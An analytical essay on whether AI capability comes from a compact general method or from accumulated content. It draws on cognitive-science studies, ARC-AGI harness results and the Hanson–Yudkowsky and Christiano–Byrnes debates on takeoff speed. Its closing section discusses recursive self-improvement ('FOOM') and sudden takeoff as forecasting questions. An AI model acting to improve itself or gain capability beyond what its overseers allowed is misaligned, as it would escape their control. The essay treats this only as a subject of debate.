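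A better test would take away the familiar concepts and leave the rules unchanged. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues did this to a simple video game by changing how everything looked, so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and enemies. People took about twice as long to finish the disguised game, while a program that learned by trial and error did about equally well on both versions. The players could still finish the game without their usual concepts, but much of their speed had come from those concepts.

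### Is human thought Bayesian?

Imagining a few games and counting the results is a rough way of estimating a probability. Many cognitive scientists go further and argue that human thought in general approximates Bayesian inference. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how much a film will earn in total if it has taken a certain amount so far, or how long a man of a given age will live. If $t$ is the amount so far, $T$ is the total, and the question could equally well have come at any point along the way, then

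$$P(T \mid t) \propto \frac{P(T)}{T} \quad \text{for } T \ge t$$

The best guess depends on the prior $P(T)$. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the predicted lifespan for a man of 18 should be close to that average, while the prediction for a man of 83 should be a few years above his current age. Film earnings are closer to a power law, in which $P(T)$ is proportional to $T^{-\gamma}$, and the median prediction is then $2^{1/\gamma}\,t$. With $\gamma = 1.5$, a film that has earned \$40 million so far should earn about \$63 million in total.

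Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from real records, and people's typical answers were close to the Bayesian answers for most questions. People guessed too high for the reigns of pharaohs, but their guesses were what one would expect from correct reasoning based on a mistaken idea of how long pharaohs ruled.

These results were averages over many people. In 2008 Michael Mozer and colleagues showed that a crowd could produce almost the same averages if each person remembered only a couple of past cases and picked the smallest one that was still possible. Nobody in such a crowd would represent a full prior or apply Bayes' rule. As with the program that predicts coin throws by counting heads, accurate answers don't show that Bayesian inference produced them.

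In 2012, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian models "just-so stories", because a modeller who can choose the prior, the likelihoods and the penalties for errors after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal. One of their examples is the illusion that faint patterns move more slowly than vivid ones. Modellers explained it with a prior that favours slow movement and has more influence when the evidence is weak. But at high speeds faint patterns can seem to move faster, and modellers have to change the model to explain this.

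Matt Jones and Bradley Love had argued a year earlier that Bayes' rule itself explains little. They saw it as a kind of vote counting, and thought the interesting psychology lay in the hypotheses and where they come from. If they are right, much of the ability would come from the prior, as it does in networks that apply Bayes' rule exactly.

Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied to Bowers and Davis that Bayesian researchers don't generally claim that people are optimal. They use Bayesian inference as a framework for building models. Experiments can refute a particular model but not the framework, and the same is true of neural networks, which can also fit a wide range of data. This defence of the research is fair, and measuring the prior beforehand, as in the questions about films and lifespans, answers the charge that researchers fit the prior to the results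 afterwards. But their reply gives up the claim that would most help the compact core, namely that the brain has a general procedure for Bayesian inference and owes its intelligence to it.

People also make large errors on problems where Bayes' rule applies directly. In 1978 researchers described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. They asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Even if the test never misses a case, the answer is about 2%, because roughly 50 healthy people test positive for every person who has the disease. Eleven of the 60 got it right, and nearly half said 95%.

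Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that the share of correct answers to Bayesian inference problems rose from 16% to 46% when the problems gave counts of people instead of percentages, although the mathematics was the same. A general inference procedure that could take in any description of a problem should not depend so heavily on the wording.

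## Where does the capability of a trained AI system reside?

Engineers can change one part of an AI system, keep the others the same, and measure how much better or worse the system performs. This is close to replacing what a person knows while leaving the brain as it was, which nobody can do. The table lists the parts that could account for the system's capability.

| Part | What it is | How to test its contribution |
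|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The arrangement of units in the network | Train a different network on the same data |
| Learning algorithm | The procedure that adjusts the weights, and what it rewards | Train the same network in another way |
| Training data | The text, images or games the network learns from | Train the same network on other data |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Edit or delete some of them |
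| Computation at the time of use | The reasoning or search behind each answer | Allow more or fewer steps |
| Harness | The software that manages a model's context, tools and repeated attempts | Run the same model in different software |

A trained system's capability isn't divided among its weights, training data and learning algorithm. Training data affects a finished model only through the weights, so a developer could delete all the data after training and the model would work exactly as before. But the data and the learning algorithm are needed to explain why one model's weights are better than another's.

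### Dividing the credit

A radio stops playing music when its fuse is removed, even though the fuse doesn't produce the music. So asking what changes when part of an AI system is changed is clearer than asking where its capability resides. The answer depends on what replaces the part. Replacing a transformer network with a slightly different one may make no difference, while replacing it with a network from the 1990s may ruin the system.

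The answer also depends on the other parts. Suppose researchers build four systems and score each out of 100 on unfamiliar problems.

| | Little content | A lot of content |
|---|---|---|
| **No general method** | 5 | 12 |
| **General method** | 8 | 90 |

If the researchers add the method first, it gains 3 points, and the content then gains 82. If they add the content first, it gains 7 points, and the method then gains 78. So the method contributes either 3 points or 78, depending on the order. The number of points that appear only when both are present is

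$$90 - 12 - 8 + 5 = 75$$

out of a total gain of 85. Averaging over the two orders would give the method 40.5 points and the content 44.5, but this merely splits the 75 joint points in half. It doesn't reveal who earned them.

If the scores had been 5, 45, 35 and 75, the method would have added 30 points with or without the content, and we could credit 30 points to the method and 40 to the content. MYCIN was closer to the case in the table, since neither its rules nor its inference procedure was any use alone. We can still ask which part a particular system lacks. For example, a system that scores 12 in the table has plenty of content, so its developers should work on the method.

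### Pope and Karpathy

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that powerful cognition comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had said that people are not fully general because evolution suited them better to throwing things than to programming. Pope answered that evolution gave people a learning process with some biases, and that people adapt to something unfamiliar by changing their training data, for instance by reading a book about it.

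Pope's main evidence from AI is that the transformer, which researchers designed for language, can also learn to recognise images, play games and process audio with almost no changes. An image model differs from a language model mostly in its data. Pope also listed eleven approaches that are more elaborate, such as networks that edit their own weights and programs that search for better training procedures, and said that most of them don't work very well.

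Experiments that change only the data support part of this. In 2024 Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, trained copies of a small language model on 350 billion tokens each. One copy learned from ordinary web pages, and the other only from pages that a classifier had rated as educational. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the educational pages raised the score from 33% to 37%, where guessing would give 25%. On school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

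But the transformer's success with different kinds of data shows mainly that the data determine which skills a network acquires. The learning process may still have a large effect on how well or how quickly the network acquires them. By adolescence, a child has heard something like 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. Children also see, touch and act, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large suggests that the learning process, or what it starts from, matters a great deal.

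In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a small "cognitive core", a model that keeps the ability to think after losing most of its memorised knowledge. In his view, training on internet text both stores facts in the network and teaches it procedures for solving problems and learning from examples. He suspects that the stored facts can hold a model back, because it relies on them when it should be working something out. A core could look up the facts it needed. Karpathy guessed that in about 20 years a core with a billion weights might be enough.

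This claim is weaker than the one about a compact core. A billion weights at the usual 16 bits each take up two gigabytes, more than twice as much as the human genome. Although Karpathy's core is small compared with today's leading models, it is far larger than Bayes' rule, and it would have to learn its procedures from data.

Two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 show that one model can recall far fewer facts than another and still reason almost as well. The larger has 117 billion weights and the smaller 21 billion. On the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, they scored 92.5% and 91.7% without tools. On short factual questions without internet access, the larger answered 16.8% correctly and the smaller 6.7%.

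Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, tested the idea more directly in 2025. They removed directions in a model's weights that matter to a few memorised passages and hardly at all to other text. The model's ability to recite those passages fell from nearly 100% to about 3%. It kept at least 95% of its earlier scores on logical reasoning, but only 66% to 86% on arithmetic, and it got worse at recalling facts without a text to consult.

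These results support Karpathy only on memorised passages and isolated facts. The edited model retained English and the meanings of thousands of words, which it needed to follow the logic problems. The smaller OpenAI model retained a lot of mathematics. Nobody has removed a model's concepts, heuristics and models of the world and found that it could still think. Pope and Karpathy may both be right if simple learning on complex data produces a network from which facts are easy to remove but concepts are not.

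### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers usually train a reasoning model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make rewarded answers more likely. If the second stage creates new abilities, much of the model's capability comes from the learning algorithm, but if it only selects among things the base model could already do, most of the capability comes from the first stage and its data.

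In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or questions about images. Each model made many attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better when only one attempt was allowed, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose to dozens or hundreds.

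A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves 70 of them 90% of the time and the other 30 never. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 10 on average and the trained model 63. With 50 attempts per problem, the base model solves more than 99 on average, while the trained model still solves only 70.

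Yue and colleagues gave a model with seven billion weights 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions solved the same 19 problems. The base version solved four more, and the trained version solved no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new patterns of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve.

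The number of attempts makes the AIME results hard to interpret. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning on the hardest problems and found valid solutions for most of them. But later in 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter standard, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model even with 1,024 attempts.

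Longer training may also matter. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used a method they called ProRL to train a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including many logic puzzles. The starting model failed every attempt at some puzzles that the trained model solved on nearly every attempt. The improvement was largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems, where the starting model was already good, training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve and sometimes narrowed it. The starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so it was not a pure base model.

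Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that earlier data wouldn't influence the results. They first taught a model what each function does, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model then solved some problems with longer chains of functions than any in its training. Practice on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did imitating correct solutions to the combined problems. So reinforcement learning taught the model to combine skills, although the model needed to have the individual skills first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model, in this case by presenting problems in a planned order.

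The distinction between adding an ability and selecting one becomes less useful on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. On a 1,000-step task, nobody would ever see the base model succeed at 90% per step, but at 99.9% it would succeed 37% of the time. Training would have added no new kind of step, but the model could now complete a task that it would not have completed before in any realistic number of attempts.

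Reinforcement learning can create abilities from nothing, as it did when AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random weights. Even random play in Go produces some wins to learn from, but a random network writing text would practically never produce a proof. Yue and colleagues suggest that the limits they found may arise because training explores the range of possible texts poorly, or because the model doesn't interact repeatedly with an environment that would give it new experience.

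### Why some models improve more

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 10% chance of success, at least one will succeed 81% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, the figure falls to 1.6%, and the model hardly ever gets a signal to learn from.

This helps explain why, in the number-puzzle experiment by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, the Qwen model ended up solving about 60% of the puzzles and Llama only about 30%. Qwen's habits of checking and backtracking gave the reward something useful to reinforce. Llama improved about as much as Qwen once the researchers trained it to predict mathematical text rich in these habits. Text with few examples of the habits did not help in this way.

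Checking and backtracking are general methods, but in this experiment Llama learned them from the data, and reinforcement learning made it use them more often. Neither its architecture nor the reward had to change.

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues took a Qwen model that specialises in mathematics and trained it with random rewards. Its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't contain information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from what was already in the weights. The model had often worked through problems by writing computer code, which helped it, and the training made this much more common. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so an experiment on a single family can mislead us about what reinforcement learning contributes.

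### Where better algorithms came from

Architectures and training procedures have also improved, and researchers measure the improvement by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. A 2024 estimate implied that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

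They first removed modern improvements from small models, one at a time, and measured how much more computation each model then needed. Together, the improvements they tested increased training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Other inventions, which they assessed from published work, added less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

The explanation is that some improvements help more in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that most language models used before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, while many other improvements helped about equally at every size. By extending these trends to the largest models of 2023, the researchers could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers. The benefit of better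 balancing model size and the amount of training data also depended on scale.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old and a new architecture are equally good when each trains with $10^{15}$ operations, and that the old one needs more computation as the scale $C$ increases, by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{0.3}$$

The new architecture is about 8 times as efficient as the old one at $10^{18}$ operations and about 250 times as efficient at $10^{23}$. A researcher who tested both at $10^{15}$ would conclude that the architecture makes no difference.

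Much of the improvement therefore comes from the transformer and the growth in computing power together, just as it does from method and content in the table of invented scores. The results also count against a simple reading of Pope's claim, because one change to the architecture greatly improved learning from the same kind of text. But the transformer is a better way of absorbing data and doesn't add a procedure for planning or inference, so we can learn little from its success about whether such a procedure is what makes a system intelligent. The estimates also depend on extending trends far beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues could afford to train.

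### Very small models that solve puzzles

In 2025 two tiny networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI puzzles. They should have done badly on such hard reasoning problems if most capability lay in content. One was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights introduced by Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence. They reported that it solved 40.3% of the original puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on about 1,000 examples.

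HRM improves its answer in rounds. One part of the network updates quickly and works out details, while another updates slowly and guides the first. Their result becomes the starting point for the next round, up to 16 times. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round, so the network learns to improve imperfect answers. Wang and colleagues modelled the fast and slow parts on the brain and considered them central.

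ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, examined HRM in August 2025 and confirmed that it was good for its size, with 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. It then changed one part at a time:

- An ordinary transformer of about the same size, in place of the fast and slow parts, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM.
- One extra round of improvement raised the score by 13 points compared with none, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Using many rounds during training mattered more than using them at the end.
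- When HRM trained only on the example pairs from the test puzzles, without any other puzzles, its score on a public set fell from 41% to 31%.
- HRM needed rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of each puzzle in training, but 300 copies per puzzle worked about as well as 1,000.

Most of HRM's score therefore came from repeated improvement and from training on the test puzzles' own examples. The contest rules allow this training because the answers stay hidden, but it means HRM learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. When HRM solves a puzzle, it gets only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, not the examples, so it must already have learned what the code means.

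Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea in October 2025. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network with 7 million weights that alternately revises its working notes and its answer. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, which has about 96,000 times as many weights, had scored 15.8% and 1.3%. Much larger models have since reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but TRM shows that a small network with a suitable procedure can solve many puzzles of this kind.

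TRM's procedure is quite general, but it produces specialized networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate weights for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. She also tried the same procedure with two architectures. One, whose layers mix information between squares in a fixed pattern, solved 87.4% of the Sudokus and none of the mazes. The other, which uses attention as a transformer does, solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes. Later in 2025, Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues found that a trained TRM solved nothing when given blank or random puzzle codes.

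By Chollet's definition, HRM and TRM do well within a narrow range, because they gain skill from very little experience. They can't read a question, and they need more training for a new puzzle. An ordinary search program, given the rules, can also solve any normal Sudoku in a fraction of a second. HRM and TRM are good evidence that repeated refinement can replace much stored content on small, well-defined grids. They are not examples of Karpathy's cognitive core, which would need to handle new problems of many kinds without further training.

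### One model, two harnesses

The harness can greatly change a model's performance even when its weights stay the same. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score is based on the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the player needs, squared. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that if a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets 1% for that level. A low score may therefore reflect wasted moves as well as failure.

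In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

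| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores are 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the other. Going from no reasoning to maximum reasoning adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the other, partly because hardly any points are left to gain. The two parts overlap here, whereas in the invented table they depended on each other. A model that remembers its earlier conclusions needs less reasoning than one that has to work out the game again at every turn. ARC Prize reports single runs, so small differences mean little, and the low score at low effort may be partly chance.

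OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing a sixth as much output. These settings let the model use an ability it already had, since they contain no information about the games.

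Even so, the harness accounts for only part of Astra's success. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the better model added 55 points, compared with 37 from changing Astra's harness. TNW's title therefore overstates the harness's contribution. Here too, the size of each contribution depends on whether the model or the harness is changed first, since Sol gained only 25 points from similar settings, though on a different set of games.

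A harness can also contain the solution to a problem. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that scored 95.3% on the public games, and people had put as much of their own understanding into it as they could. In cases like these, the capability came largely from the people who wrote the harness.

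A harness that provides a procedure without the answers is more interesting for the question of general methods. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema. It has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. If a prediction fails, the model revises the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the Standard harness.

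Of these results, this is the best evidence for an explicit general method, because forming hypotheses, testing them and searching for a plan would work in many kinds of environment. But Zeng and colleagues measured the score themselves on games that anyone can study, and ARC Prize has not verified it. They also reran the model with more reasoning on games where it had scored below 80%, and kept the better result. The method also works only with a model that can guess the rules of an unfamiliar game and write them as code, which earlier language models could not do reliably.

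Astra seems to need less of this help. When ARC Prize let it run code in another harness, it wrote its own programs for reading the board, searching and planning. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then wrote others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. Astra's weights contained enough knowledge of programming to produce these searches without anyone supplying them, although it needed the harness to run them. A general method that programmers first build around a model can therefore later be learned by a better model.

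By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed five entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that scored above 97%. A smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of this gap may come from the software, since the list doesn't separate the two harnesses, but the gap suggests that skill at finding the rule behind a static grid doesn't necessarily carry over to exploring a game.

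Astra also learned the games with little practice. In the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. This efficiency is closer to what Chollet means by intelligence than a high score alone. But the number of actions leaves out what Astra learned in training, which his formula counts as experience. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* called training aimed at this kind of task a plausible reason, though Anthropic had not explained the improvement. We can't tell how much of a model's efficiency comes from a general way of learning and how much from familiar content unless we know how many similar games it has practised on. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real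 world.

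## What would a compact core mean for the pace and safety of AI progress?

If general intelligence has a compact core that nobody has found yet, a small group might find it and suddenly build a system that is better at almost everything. If capability is mostly content, progress might be gradual and come from many contributors. Both forecasts need further assumptions. The question also matters for safety, because a single search that pursues whatever goal it is given might be easier to redirect than a large collection of heuristics.

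### What each forecast assumes

If ability in physics, law and programming all depends on one short algorithm that no AI system has, adding it to a system would improve its work in all three fields at once. A few people could write the algorithm, and their rivals might see no steady improvement beforehand to warn them.

Several things could still make progress gradual. The algorithm might need more computing power than anyone has, a crude version might be useful years before the full one, or rivals might copy it within weeks. The new system would also have to learn about particular subjects, and some of that takes time however well it thinks. Suppose thinking takes 80% of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes 20%. If a new algorithm makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

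$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/100} \approx 4.8$$

If experiments took only 1% of the time, the factor would be about 50. A compact core therefore leads to a sudden general improvement only if the system can also acquire content quickly.

The opposite forecast assumes that content is slow to collect and that no single group can collect most of it. That was true of Cyc, whose staff wrote down facts by hand, but it is less true of neural networks. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, but training on them took months. A company can then copy the trained network's weights to other computers almost immediately. So even if capability is mostly content, it could grow quickly, and a few companies could control most of it.

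### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about these assumptions on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or hours it would become far more capable than anything else and start producing advances that would take people decades. His main reason was that an AI could improve itself. For example, if programmers ask an AI for a better way to store memories and it finds one, it can store its own memories that way and may then be better at the next redesign.

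He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference decides whether the reaction dies out or grows. If each neutron releases 0.9994 new ones on average, only about one in 400 remains after 10,000 rounds. If each releases 1.0006, there are about 400 times as many as at the start. The comparison illustrates how self-improvement could take off suddenly, but it isn't evidence that each improvement to an AI would make the next one easy enough to sustain the growth.

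Hanson replied with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. These tools did not make the team vastly more productive, even at improving the tools, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community. He compared minds to cities, which work well because people have got many details right. He argued that nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to suddenly produce a city far better than all the others.

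Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Cyc. Hanson admired it and accepted Lenat's view that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English words in a program with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but Cyc would have nothing to connect its symbols to the real world. Hanson answered that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced all their words. He is right that the test is unfair to a system whose skill is conversation, but people can also connect words to what they see and do, which Cyc could not.

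In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the main question was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them very important, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI. His evidence included humans' success compared with chimpanzees and their many errors of reasoning. Hanson replied that culture explains the success. He also argued that the errors may be a reasonable tradeoff for thinking quickly and with little computation, so avoiding them might take more computation but no new design.

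Yudkowsky also pointed out that inventing science had led to progress in many fields. Hanson answered that science required enough people in contact with one another, but no change to the brain. He also cited economic research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. That is a good reason to expect AI to progress through many small improvements, but evidence about what usually happens can't rule out an unusually important discovery.

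### Was AlphaGo Zero evidence?

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate. The program was simpler and stronger than earlier versions, though it used none of the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI redesigning itself.

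Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn from its own games. But he thought Hanson's view now depended on the strong assumption that the real world contains a great deal of information that even a very fast AI would learn slowly, whether from experience or from people.

Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for rapid progress on narrow tasks. Sorting algorithms and linear regression are also simple, general and superhuman at what they do, but they haven't brought human-level AI much closer. AlphaGo Zero added one more useful tool, but most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools. He thought the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be much better evidence.

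AlphaGo Zero is evidence that superhuman skill in a difficult field doesn't require human knowledge or many specialised components. It is weak evidence about general intelligence, because both sides could expect simple designs to succeed at some narrow tasks. It also still needed content, but it generated its own instead of using human content, playing 4.9 million games against itself in the first three days. The same number of day-long laboratory experiments would take more than 13,000 years one after another, or about 13 years in a thousand laboratories at once.

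The assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson is therefore plausible for knowledge that has to come from slow experiments, but much less so for knowledge that people have already written down, as language models soon showed.

### Scoring the debate

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went through the predictions in the debate and asked who would have been less surprised by what had happened since.

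| Question | Whose view did better, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|
| Is a hand-written collection of facts like Cyc promising? | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer simulations of whole human brains? | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system carry over to others? | Hanson |
| Does progress need a great deal of computing power? | Hanson |
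| Does an AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Unclear |
| Will a few insights be enough? | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better than Yudkowsky. Hanson's clearest win was on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that an ordinary desktop computer of the time, and perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. AI progress since 2012 has depended on far larger machines.

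Commenters disputed several of these verdicts. One thought that sending the transformer's design back to 2008 would have helped researchers more than sending modern chips. That claim is doubtful if most of the transformer's advantage appears only at large scale, as Gundlach's estimates suggest. Another said that companies mostly train new models from scratch, which fits Yudkowsky's view that it would be hard to transfer what one AI system had learned to another. Researchers can combine networks by averaging their weights, but this works best when the networks started from the same trained model.

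Another objection is that Hanson expected different skills to need a lot of separate engineering, so his followers should have been surprised that one network could learn so many. And if informed readers still disagree about how a prediction turned out, the prediction may have been too vague to score. The total is also weak evidence for or against a compact core, because 1a3orn could not decide the two questions closest to that issue.

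Large language models partly fit both sides' views. The learning method is simple. Karpathy's program nanoGPT, which can train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each. With much the same method, a network can learn to translate, write programs and answer legal questions. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view that intelligence rests on a few general insights. But the method produces a capable model only with enormous amounts of computation and human writing, and what the model learns is stored in billions of weights. That fits Hanson's emphasis on content and computing power, although the model acquired its content through training instead of from people entering facts.

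Yudkowsky later said he had argued in the debate that general designs would carry over between fields, and that models like GPT-3 had gone even further in this direction than he expected. 1a3orn searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would carry over in this way but found none.

The transformer also shows that a single insight need not cause a sudden jump. Its inventors published it in 2017, so every company could use it, and its benefits grew over years as companies built larger models.

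### Would a worse version come first?

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson. Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is compatible with a compact core. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse AI will already be worth a great deal and will change the world before the better one arrives.

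Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with around 3% in recent decades. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

His argument fails if early versions of the core are nearly useless, and people's success compared with chimpanzees might be an example. According to a comment under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, if simple changes to chimpanzees would make them much better at accumulating culture, simple changes to neural networks might also make them much more capable.

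But a comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out that this works only if AI researchers miss the changes for a long time. Evolution selected for short-term reproductive success, not for culture. AI researchers deliberately look for capability, so they are more likely to find a simple and powerful change early, though they could still overlook one for a long time.

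### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes thinks researchers have missed such an insight. He expects language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In 2025 he forecast that superintelligence will require a different kind of AI, with a learning algorithm similar to the one in the human cortex.

Once this new kind of AI can do anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to reach superintelligence after at most about 30 person-years of further research and at most about two calendar years. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, with less than a thousandth of the computation companies used for language models in 2022. None of this requires the AI to improve itself, although self-improvement could make the change even faster.

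He expects so little extra work mainly because he thinks the core of intelligence is fairly simple. Language models become useful early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. He expects such a system to attract little attention until it has almost reached human ability, after which more training would soon take it further.

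One reply is that a simple core can still take years of engineering. The main ideas behind language models fit in about 30 pages, yet turning them into today's models took a great deal of work. The first brain-like systems would probably be inefficient, so a company with a huge data centre could make them useful long before they ran on a gaming card. If an early version needed 1,000 times as much computation as the final one, closing that gap would take between seven and eight years at the average rate of improvement implied by the 22,000-fold estimate for language models. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner.

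Byrnes answers that imitation might hinder such a system, and that neuroscientists have already published a huge number of findings that would help fill in the details once someone understood the main idea. A commenter added that copying a steam engine piece by piece may produce nothing useful until the last piece is in place. But evolution had to build the brain in stages, each working well enough for the animal to survive, which suggests partial versions can be useful.

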